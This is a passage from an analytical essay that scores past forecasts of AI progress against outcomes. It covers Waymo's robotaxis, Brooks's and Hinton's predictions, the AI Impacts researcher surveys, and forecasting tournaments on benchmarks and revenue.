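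Some of the hard cases have simple rules. The American driver's handbook says to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, but Waymo's cars sometimes drove past. In December 2025 the company issued a recall for a software fault that it had finished fixing in November. A year later the US road safety regulator opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator had identified came after the fix. The regulator has not yet established the cause, but tacit knowledge can't explain the failures, because the rule is written down. Being able to state a rule is evidently not enough to make a car follow it every time. Rivers describes two further recalls on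 30 November 2026, after cars entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police officers' hand signals.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that systems can learn such cases, but often only by doing the real job, which limits how fast they can improve. In their conversation *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from AI, asked him what would happen if skills learned in games and simulations carried over to the real world. He agreed that this would count heavily against his view. Waymo's record fits his argument fairly well, since the company simulated driving on an enormous scale and its cars still had trouble with school buses on real streets.

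Proving that the cars are safe takes even longer than making them safe. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If driverless cars were exactly as dangerous, the chance that they would cover *n* miles without a death would be

*e*^(−*rn*)

where *r* is the number of deaths per mile. This chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so a company needs about 275 million miles without a death to be reasonably sure that its cars are safer. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock published this calculation at RAND in 2016. They estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years.

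Waymo reached that distance only in 2026, after people had died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025, for instance, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stationary cars that included an empty Waymo, killing someone in another car. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, whoever was at fault. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so safety can be judged after fewer miles by counting them. By 2025, a peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles had found 85% fewer serious injuries, eWeek reported.

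The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and several smaller businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million, according to Hong. In California, 47.9% of the miles Waymo drove that quarter had no passenger in the car. Waymo has begun to replace its converted Jaguars with a cheaper vehicle, the Ojai, but only about 300 were in service in August, according to ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026).

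Finally, governments can withdraw permission to operate. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked down, and the company was not open about it. California suspended Cruise's permit, and its owner, General Motors, gave up on the robotaxi service in December 2024. Waymo did not get approval to expand from five Californian counties to 18 until August 2026.

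### Capability or deployment?

*Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay about how slowly working technologies spread, uses self-driving cars as an example. It notes that Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago and argues that governments had plenty of time to prepare. The point about governments is fair, but the cars of 2010 still needed a person at the wheel, so most of those 15 years passed before there was a driverless taxi to deploy.

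It is reasonable to date the capability to 2020 in quiet, sunny suburbs and to 2024 in a dense city, when anyone in San Francisco could order a Waymo. Brin's three-year error was therefore entirely about capability. Zimmer expected most Lyft rides to be driverless by 2021. About three years of his error come from capability, and the two or more years since 2024 are deployment lag, which will keep growing until his forecast comes true. Capability still accounts for most of the error in promises due around 2020.

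The numbers make this division look more precise than it is. A car that can drive well for a million miles is more capable than one that can do so for only 1,000, and a company can learn which it has built only by using its cars on a large scale.

### Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a long list of predictions about cars, robots and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Many people thought he was a pessimist. Most of his dates are "no earlier than" dates, and some are deadlines.

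| Category | Prediction | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in part of a major US city | No earlier than 2032 | San Francisco, 2024 |
| Cars | Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Waymo in 15 cities by October 2026 |
| Cars | Electric cars reach 30% of US sales | No earlier than 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
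| Robots and AI | A widely accepted "next big thing" beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Large language models, 2023, by Brooks's account |
| Robots and AI | A laboratory robot carries a parcel from a van into a house | No earlier than 2025 | None by January 2026 |
| Spaceflight | Two American companies have put people in orbit | By 2022 | 2020 and 2024 |
| Spaceflight | Cargo for later crews lands on Mars | No earlier than 2026 | No launch in time to arrive by then |

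Brooks's clearest mistake is in the first row, where his date was at least eight years too late. He accepts that Waymo's service looks and feels like the one he described, but does not fully count it because remote employees help the cars. He wrote that people believe this happens every few miles. The Californian figures in Hubbard suggest much less help. Remote staff assisted a stopped car 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about once every 206 miles. Cars may also have received advice without stopping. Passengers still get a taxi ride without a driver, though, so it is fairer to count the full eight years as an error.

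Brooks's pessimism about the spread of the service has held up much better. In January 2026 Waymo served five cities and had promised five more, and Brooks thought it unlikely to reach 50 before 2028. Waymo then tripled its number of cities in ten months, faster than it had promised, but to reach 50 it would have to more than triple that number again by the end of 2027. Brooks also noted that none of the ten cities Waymo served or had promised in January regularly gets much snow.

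In robotics and AI, his predictions about physical tasks, including the dexterity of robot hands, have mostly been right so far. It is less clear that he was right about a "next big thing" beyond deep learning, because large language models are themselves a form of deep learning and, judged strictly, do not count. He also predicted that a conversational system with long-term memory would be in use by 2025, and now says that this was too optimistic. He may be judging himself too harshly, since by then several chatbots could save notes from one conversation and use them in the next.

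Spaceflight progressed more slowly than Brooks expected, although his dates were already much later than those of the rocket company SpaceX. The big exception is SpaceX's Falcon 9, whose total launches rose from 46 to 582 in eight years. Brooks had made no prediction about Falcon 9 launches and says that the growth astonished him.

Brooks thinks he was a little too optimistic overall. That judgment depends partly on how he reads his own dates. Strictly speaking, "no earlier than 2027" is wrong only if the event happens before 2027, so someone who wrote "no earlier than 2100" beside everything could never be too optimistic. Brooks deserves credit for choosing dates close enough to be risky. But his list is less useful for predicting when things will arrive than for showing that many take longer than companies promise.

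### Hinton and the radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in November 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He called it "completely obvious" that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", but added that it might take ten. The five-year deadline passed in November 2021 and the ten-year deadline in November 2026.

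Radiologists had heard similar claims before. In 1998, American regulators approved a program that marked suspicious spots on mammograms (breast X-rays). In a 2007 study of 43 clinics, Joshua Fenton and colleagues found that those using such programs did about 20% more biopsies without clearly finding more cancers. The programs relied largely on features that engineers had chosen by hand.

Systems that learned from examples did much better. In 2020 Scott McKinney and colleagues at Google tested one on old mammograms for which they knew whether the woman had later developed cancer. On the American images, it missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms than the original radiologists had. In a separate test, it also outscored all six participating radiologists.

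Results on old images don't always carry over to a new hospital. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to find pneumonia in chest X-rays, and it usually did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. A network could also tell almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from. If one hospital has sicker patients, a network can use the hospital to help predict pneumonia, rather than relying only on signs of disease in the lungs.

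The best evidence from actual use comes from a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. For half of the women, a program rated the risk first, and only one radiologist read the low-risk images. A radiologist still looked at every image. Radiologists found 29% more cancers in this group, with 44% less reading. In results published in 2026, the group also had slightly fewer cancers that appeared between screenings (1.55 per 1,000 women instead of 1.76), though the difference could be due to chance. American clinics would save less reading this way because they usually have only one radiologist read each mammogram.

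A screening program has to answer only one question about one kind of image, while a radiologist may see a broken wrist, a brain scan and an unexpected shadow on a kidney in the same morning. In September 2025 researchers gave 50 difficult cases of many kinds to specialists and to general AI models. The specialists got 83% right and the best model, GPT-5, got 30%. Two months later a new Google model got 51%, above the trainee radiologists' 45%. At that pace, a gap measured in 2025 is poor evidence of how models compare with specialists at the end of 2026.

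### What else radiologists do

Reading images is also only part of a radiologist's job. A study at three Canadian hospitals found that radiologists spent 36% of their time on it and the rest on work such as advising other doctors, carrying out procedures, choosing the right scan and supervising trainees.

Suppose that software halves the time spent reading scans and changes nothing else. A radiologist then saves 18% of the working week and can handle about 22% more patients (1/0.82 ≈ 1.22). If the number of scans grows by 3% a year, the extra work uses up that saving in less than seven years. Cheaper and faster scans may also lead doctors to order more of them.

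Employment of radiologists has grown since Hinton's advice. The *New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, and used over 250 AI models. That year, Deena Mousa wrote in *Works in Progress* magazine that American hospitals were offering a record 1,208 training places in radiology. Radiologists' average income was about $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. In a 2024 European survey, 48% of the radiologists who answered were using AI at work, up from 20% in 2018.

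Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

A system beat radiologists on a test of reading mammograms in 2020, so by that measure his five-year forecast was about a year too cautious. If doing better than radiologists means reading every kind of scan, no system could do that as of late 2025, and his forecast was at least four years too early. Because of deployment lag, hospitals that could have used a good screening program in 2020 were often still testing one years later. Regulators wanted evidence from patients, and somebody had to be legally responsible for a missed cancer.

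Even if Hinton had been right about the date and adoption had been immediate, his advice to stop training radiologists would still have been unjustified. It also assumed that machines that read scans better than people do would leave radiologists with too little work. A medical student who ignored Hinton and started radiology training in 2017 finished in about 2022, after Hinton's first deadline, and had no trouble finding a job.

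## 2016–2024: AI researchers give dates task by task

Hinton's forecast was about one profession. In the same year, 2016, the research project AI Impacts began asking large numbers of AI researchers about many tasks, from folding laundry to winning at poker. It repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost the same wording, so we can compare the answers with what happened and with each other.

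For the first survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. The 2022 survey covered the same two conferences and had 738 respondents. For the 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) expanded the invitation to six conferences and journals, and 2,778 people (15%) replied. The December 2024 survey had 1,580 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and its results were not published until September 2026.

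People with strong opinions may be more willing to answer such a survey. To limit this, the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offered $50. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. People who had studied in Asia were somewhat less likely to take part, and they tended to expect advanced AI sooner, so the dates would probably have been slightly earlier if everyone had responded.

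Respondents forecast when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year if it chose to. In 2016 each person received four tasks drawn at random from a list of 32, so only 24 to 52 people gave a forecast for each task. By 2023 the list had grown to 39 tasks, with about 250 forecasts for each.

### From three answers to one date

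Each respondent supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. Half gave the number of years until they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that the task would be feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

The researchers then drew a smooth curve for each person. They assumed that the chance of the task being feasible within *t* years is

*F*(*t*) = (1/Γ(*k*)) ∫₀^(*t*/*θ*) *u*^(*k*−1) *e*^(−*u*) d*u*

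This is the gamma distribution. The value *k* sets the shape of the curve, *θ* stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. The researchers choose the *k* and *θ* that bring the curve closest to the person's three answers. To combine people's forecasts, they average the probabilities for each year and report the year in which the average reaches 50%.

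A few confident researchers can move the date of a combined forecast a long way. Suppose three researchers put the chance that AI will be able to do some task by 2040 at 95%, 35% and 20%. The average is 50%, so the combined forecast is 2040, even though two of the three think AI will probably take longer.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, re-examined the individual answers from 2023. A curve with two adjustable values usually can't pass exactly through three points, and some of the fits were bad. One person had put a 90% chance on an event within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Using curves that passed through every point hardly changed the combined dates. Using the median probability instead of the average changed them much more, and Adamczewski had very little confidence that either method was better.

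### Different wording, different dates

Researchers usually give different forecasts when asked for a year than when asked for a probability, although the two should agree. In 2016, the median respondent asked for a year saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 40 years. HLMI means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents asked for the probability of HLMI within the same 40 years put it at only 30%. The gap had not narrowed by 2023, when respondents saw an even chance within 17 years under one method and 34 under the other.

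Question wording also affected forecasts for narrow tasks. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists the answers separately for each wording. For writing a high-school history essay that would get high marks, one group gave a 50% chance within 7 years, while the other gave 25% within 10 years and 50% within 20. The research organisation Rethink Priorities checked ten tasks and found that the probability question produced later dates for five, the same dates for three and earlier dates for two. Nobody knows which wording produces better forecasts, so AI Impacts gives both equal weight.

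A much larger gap appears when the question is about occupations instead of tasks.

| Survey | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that machines can do every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The 2016 answers are very hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job. Yet the respondents who named years put machines that could do every task 40 years away and machines that could do AI research, a single occupation, 50 years away. On the question that asked for probabilities, the median answer was a 10% chance that machines could do all tasks within 20 years and a 0.01% chance that they could do all occupations.

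Grace and colleagues offer several explanations for the gap. Only the question about tasks came with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Some respondents may have pictured employers actually replacing their staff, although the instructions were to think about feasibility. Before the question about all occupations, respondents also had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job they expected to be among the last, so they had just been thinking about hard cases. This last explanation seems the most likely to explain a large share of the gap, but the surveys were not designed to separate it from the others.

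Any single date quoted from these surveys therefore depends on the wording of the question. Adamczewski found that journalists have mostly quoted the earlier date. He prefers to merge the two questions and report a range, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Even this range doesn't show how much the respondents disagreed, since the middle half of them put the chance by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

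### Fifteen forecasts from 2016

HLMI has not arrived, so nobody can score those dates yet, but AI can now do many of the narrow tasks. The table below covers 15 of the 32 tasks and uses the combined forecasts in Grace and colleagues, counted from 2016. Except for the Atari games, the arrival years up to 2023 are the judgments of the blogger Scott Alexander in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023). A question mark means the arrival is open to dispute. "Not by 2023" means Alexander did not count the task as done, so the table gives only a limit on the error.

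| Task | Forecast | Arrived | Date error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Language and reasoning** | | | |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2023 | 2022 | +1 |
| Write down accented speech in a noisy place | 2024 | 2022 | +2 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2024 | 2021? | +3 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2022 | +4 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | 2023? | +3 |
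| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025 | +25 |
| Routinely find and prove publishable theorems | 2059 | 2026? | +33 |
| **Games** | | | |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2019 | Not by 2023 | −4 or worse |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019 | +1 |
| Beat the best players at StarCraft II | 2022 | Not by 2023? | −1 or worse |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | 2020? | +5 |
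| Beat the best Go players after no more practice games than they have had | 2034 | Not by 2023 | +11 at most |
| **Physical work** | | | |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Not by 2023 | −1 or worse |
| Assemble any Lego set | 2024 | Not by 2023 | +1 at most |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km on two legs | 2028 | 2026? | +2 |

Two of the disputes over when AI achieved a task matter little. OpenAI's Codex could write a sorting program in 2021, but its training data included many such programs, and the task said that the system gets only a description and some examples. Rethink Priorities counted the task as achieved anyway, because it read the restriction as applying to the request and not to the training. It did not count the essay-writing task as achieved in February 2023, because a teacher had given two history essays by ChatGPT 9 out of 20 or less. OpenAI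 released a much stronger model, GPT-4, the following month.

StarCraft is harder to judge. DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat most professionals in 2019, but it beat Serral, one of the best players, only when he played under heavy restrictions. If beating professionals in general is enough, the date error changes from −1 or worse to +3. For Atari, Badia and colleagues at DeepMind reported in 2020 that their program Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual test set. There are hundreds of other Atari games, and neither Alexander nor Rethink Priorities accepted the task as done.

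In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, on which the best student got 90. It is less clear whether AI has achieved the task of finding and proving theorems. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026, but mathematicians had posed those problems, and the survey requires the machine to come up with the theorem as well.

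The running race has a similar complication. In April 2026 a humanoid robot made by Honor, a Chinese phone company, ran a half marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human world record. It had its own lane and ran 21 kilometres instead of 5. But its average pace was about 12 minutes per 5 kilometres, faster than any person has run that distance.

### Did the errors go in one direction?

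All seven language and reasoning tasks in the table came sooner than the researchers expected. The first five were 2.6 years early on average, and the two mathematical tasks were decades early. Some games came early and others late. Of the three physical tasks, laundry was late, the race was probably a little early, and Lego could still be early or late, based on evidence from 2023. In February 2023, Rethink Priorities found a similar split across all 32 tasks, with text and code ahead of the forecasts and games and robots behind.

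Every task in the table with an arrival year has a positive error, but this excludes the tasks AI has not yet achieved. Five of the fifteen forecasts had fallen due by 2023, and AI had managed only two of those tasks, poker and simple factual questions, but not Angry Birds, StarCraft or laundry. The researchers were too optimistic about those last three and too cautious about most of the language tasks.

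The choice of seven language tasks also makes the pattern look somewhat stronger than it is. In 2023, neither Alexander nor Rethink Priorities yet accepted that AI could translate as well as an untrained bilingual person or replace a telephone banker. The forecast for both tasks was 2024, so AI could have achieved them at most a year early.

A task can also be "feasible" without anybody having done it. A rich laboratory might have beaten the best Angry Birds players within a year if it had chosen to, so the lack of a winner is only moderately good evidence that the forecast was wrong, although researchers did hold a regular competition for the game. By the same definition, the tasks that AI did manage became feasible up to a year before the dates in the table, which makes the forecasts look slightly more cautious still.

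Alexander judged the 2016 forecasts more favorably. He counted six tasks that AI achieved earlier than forecast and six that it achieved later, and was amazed that "352 experts" had predicted exactly 2023 for the history essay. But he used only the answers of people who were asked to name a year. For the essay, that was roughly 20 people, since only 42 of the 352 received the question and about half of those were asked for a year. The other half were much more doubtful, and combining both groups moves the forecast to 2026.

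### Right about the total, weak on the order

Rethink Priorities also scored the forecasts as probabilities. Using the answers of those who had named years, it estimated that the researchers expected about 9 of the 32 tasks to be done by February 2023. By its count, 10 were, so the forecast of the total was excellent.

It judged the separate forecasts by their Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the result, counting the result as 1 if AI did the task and 0 if it did not. A 90% forecast for a task that AI then manages scores 0.01 and a 10% forecast scores 0.81, so lower is better. The researchers scored 0.21. Multiplying all their predicted waiting times by 1.5 would have raised the score to 0.26, and dividing them by 1.5 would have raised it to 0.29, so the researchers seem to have had the general speed of progress about right.

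They did much less well at telling the tasks apart. Imagine a forecaster who knew nothing about any task, but guessed that 9 of the 32 would be done and so gave each one a 28% chance. That forecaster would have scored

(10 × 0.72² + 22 × 0.28²)/32 ≈ 0.22

which is almost the same. Rethink Priorities rounded the researchers' probabilities down to 10%, 50% or 90%, which probably made their score a little worse than it should be. Still, 32 separate forecasts seem to have added very little to one good guess about the total.

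The table's order score supports the same conclusion. The fifteen tasks make 105 pairs, and the order of 74 of them was known by the time of Alexander's check, counting Atari as done and StarCraft as not done. The researchers' unrounded forecasts put 46 of those 74 pairs (62%) in the right order. Much of that success came from poker, which the researchers expected early and which was achieved first.

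The researchers did worst when comparing language with physical work. Pairing the first five language tasks with the three physical ones gives 15 comparisons, and the researchers got the order right in 8, no better than tossing a coin. They expected laundry to be automated before all five language tasks. They also expected a robot to outrun people 22 years before a machine matched the best Putnam students, but a machine matched the students first.

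### Forecasts of things that already existed

When AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, it kept every task on the list, including those AI had already done. The program Pluribus had beaten top poker professionals, including a World Series champion, in 2019, but the median respondent expected this to become feasible in 2027. By 2021, AI had sorted unfamiliar images into classes and written simple Python programs, but respondents expected both to become feasible in 2025.

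The respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done, and concluded that they had misunderstood the question. A poker specialist could also object that Pluribus had not played a real tournament, in which players' stacks of chips grow and shrink. Alexander checked the first explanation by looking at five more tasks that, in the opinion of his judges, ChatGPT managed when it came out about three months after the survey. No AI had done these when the survey went out, so the explanation could not apply to them. The respondents had put them between four and ten years away.

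By then, AI had done nine of the tasks, all sooner than the 2022 respondents expected. The respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of being done so early. They had again expected Angry Birds to come first, and the order they predicted for the tasks had little relation to the actual order (a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2).

Alexander suspects that many people answer such questions with a number of years that sounds right for the difficulty of the task, and would give the same number in any year. If everyone did this, the dates forecast in 2022 would all be six years later than those forecast in 2016. If people had fixed dates in mind and learned nothing new, the dates would not have changed. The median shift was three years, halfway between the two.

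This seems to explain much of what went wrong. The first survey took about 12 minutes and covered far more than the four tasks. Because the tasks were assigned at random, someone who worked on medical images might have had to give dates for poker, pop songs and Lego. People who publish in AI don't necessarily follow every part of the field, and most respondents had no particular reason to know what had happened in poker.

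Researchers did revise some forecasts in response to new developments. Between the first two surveys, respondents who gave years moved their forecast for the Putnam contest from 2051 to 2027, two years later than it turned out to be possible. The combined date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023. The first period included the release of GPT-3, a language model that most specialists had heard of, and the second included the release of ChatGPT, which was widely known among the public too. The 2023 survey drew on more conferences, but Grace and colleagues found that this had little effect on the answers. Many researchers seem to have changed their minds once they could try a product themselves.

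Even then, they moved their forecasts earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks in both surveys and later for the other 11, and the average shift was only one year.

### A major open problem by 2054

The 2023 respondents expected mathematics to take machines the longest of all the tasks on the list. They gave a 50% chance that a machine could install the electrical wiring in a new house within 17 years, prove publishable theorems within 22, and solve a long-standing open problem within 27, or by 2050. The example in the question was a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, respondents most often chose computing and mathematical jobs (91 answers), ahead of science, health care and management.

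Todd reports that in December 2024 the median date for solving such a problem was about 2054. This is four years later than in the 2023 survey, though the two figures may not come from the same calculation. Electricians still wire houses, but Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026. If that solution holds, the 2024 forecast was 28 years too late and the 2023 forecast 24 years too late.

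A median of 2054 puts half of the probability before that year, and some of it must have been on the next few years, so the researchers did not rule out 2026. The three large errors about mathematics are also correlated, because a system that can solve famous open problems can usually handle student contests and ordinary theorems too. But a long time horizon can't excuse the last of these forecasts, which came less than two years before the reported solution, from people who had already seen language models improve quickly at mathematics.

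## 2019–2026: short-range forecasts are scored as they fall due

The surveys of AI researchers asked about tasks, and people could argue for years about whether a machine had done one. From 2019, several organisations asked narrower questions, such as what the best score on a named benchmark would be at the end of the following year. They wrote down in advance how they would settle each question, and some paid the forecasters who came closest.

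### Contests that began before ChatGPT

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts on 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts into one. The forecasts ranged from six months to more than six years ahead. They covered benchmark scores, computing power, the number of new papers in fields of machine learning, and economic measures such as the market value of technology companies. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) used those answers to test the forecasts for bias.

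Metaculus forecasts spread probability over all the possible answers, so Prieto could check where each true answer fell within the forecast. If forecasters are unbiased, the true answer falls above the forecast's median about as often as below it. Prieto found no sign of bias across all 69 questions combined, but errors in opposite directions had cancelled. Benchmark scores tended to be higher than forecast, while computing power and paper counts tended to be lower. Economic measures were also slightly lower than forecast, though that could be chance.

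The tournament is fairly weak evidence about AI. About 30% of the forecasts did no better than treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely. Some questions also had little to do with AI because they were about supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations. Most of the answers came in before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, organised a forecasting contest in 2021 on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. The best program at the time solved about 7% of them, and the combined forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%. On the last day of that month, Google announced Minerva, a language model that solved 50.3%. The forecasters had expected a score like that in 2025, so their date error was about +3 years.

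The forecasts were also too low on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects (57.1% forecast, 67.5% actual). They were close on recognising actions in videos (73.0% against 75.3%) and a little too high on classifying pictures altered to fool the program (70.4% against 66.6%). The large misses were on the two benchmarks that language models could attempt.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Most superforecasters had earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a tournament run by an American intelligence agency. The table shows the probabilities that each group gave to outcomes that later occurred, taken from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

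| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The median superforecaster had expected the olympiad gold in 2035 and the median specialist in 2030, so their date errors are +10 and +5 years. The same few language models produced most of these four results, so the results are not independent surprises.

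The same people expected too much of green technology, so general caution about technology can't explain the misses. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median specialist predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical member of either did no better than a formula that extended the current trend.

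### What 421 people expected of 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the coming year. The 421 respondents were mostly early in their careers, and three quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that advanced AI would turn out extremely badly. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, decades earlier than the typical AI researcher expected it. The research organisation Epoch AI published the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

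| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real faults in Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple office tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
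| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers and technology the country's most important problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

On RE-Bench, the program the AI starts from scores 0 and a human expert's result scores 1. Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.

These people did much better on benchmarks than the earlier contestants, though their forecast for FrontierMath was partly lucky. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards, so the combined forecast was almost exactly right.

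The respondents' forecasts for Cybench were off by 20 points. Some thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores, because a model that wins hacking competitions might alarm regulators. Others wrote that the problems looked hard, and they did not extend the existing trend.

The revenue forecast was the worst of the underestimates. Participants could also give a range that they were 80% sure contained the true answer. Between 70% and 87% of the ranges did so for the five benchmarks, which is close to the 80% expected, but only 58% did for revenue. The survey had supplied an outdated starting figure for revenue, because its number for OpenAI came from August 2024. But Epoch AI calculates that the forecast would still have been too low with the correct figure, about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2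 billion, but it grew almost fivefold.

People who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 predicted the benchmarks slightly more accurately than people who expected it sooner, but the difference could be chance. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy had almost no relation to how dangerous they thought AI would be by 2100. So far, then, how well someone forecasts next year's benchmarks is a poor guide to whether to trust their long-range forecasts.

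### The expert panel

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people every month. The panel includes 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of the leading AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

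In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd, who had joined the panel, compared the panel's forecasts and others with eighteen months of results. The table combines his figures with the panel's reports.

| Measure | Who forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd, August 2025 | 32% at the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath | Median expert, 2025 | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
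| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | Median expert, late 2025 | 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | Median expert, spring 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of programming competition problems. The research organisation METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks it completes 80% of the time, measured in the hours a human expert would need.

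The experts forecast that it would take five years to reach a programming score that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached within weeks. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* pointed out that the score came from only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. The best earlier models had solved one each, and together they had solved three. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so luck could account for a good part of the jump.

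The forecast of time horizons is harder to excuse. The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when the starting figure was an hour and a half. While the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), that result was already within the range the typical expert and superforecaster had given for the end of the year.

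So far, forecasts for 2030 can have been proved wrong only by being too low. Murphy and colleagues also report that the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030 and driverless cars to provide 20% of ride-hailing trips. Either forecast could still turn out to be far too high. The forecasts for the end of 2026 are almost due, and those for FrontierMath, programming and revenue were too low.

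Superforecasters missed by more than the experts did, as they had in 2022. They developed their skill mostly by forecasting geopolitics, where it is usually right to assume that little will change. They seem to have noticed the problem, since by May 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability in 2028, two years earlier than the median expert's forecast.

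### The forecasts that ran ahead of events

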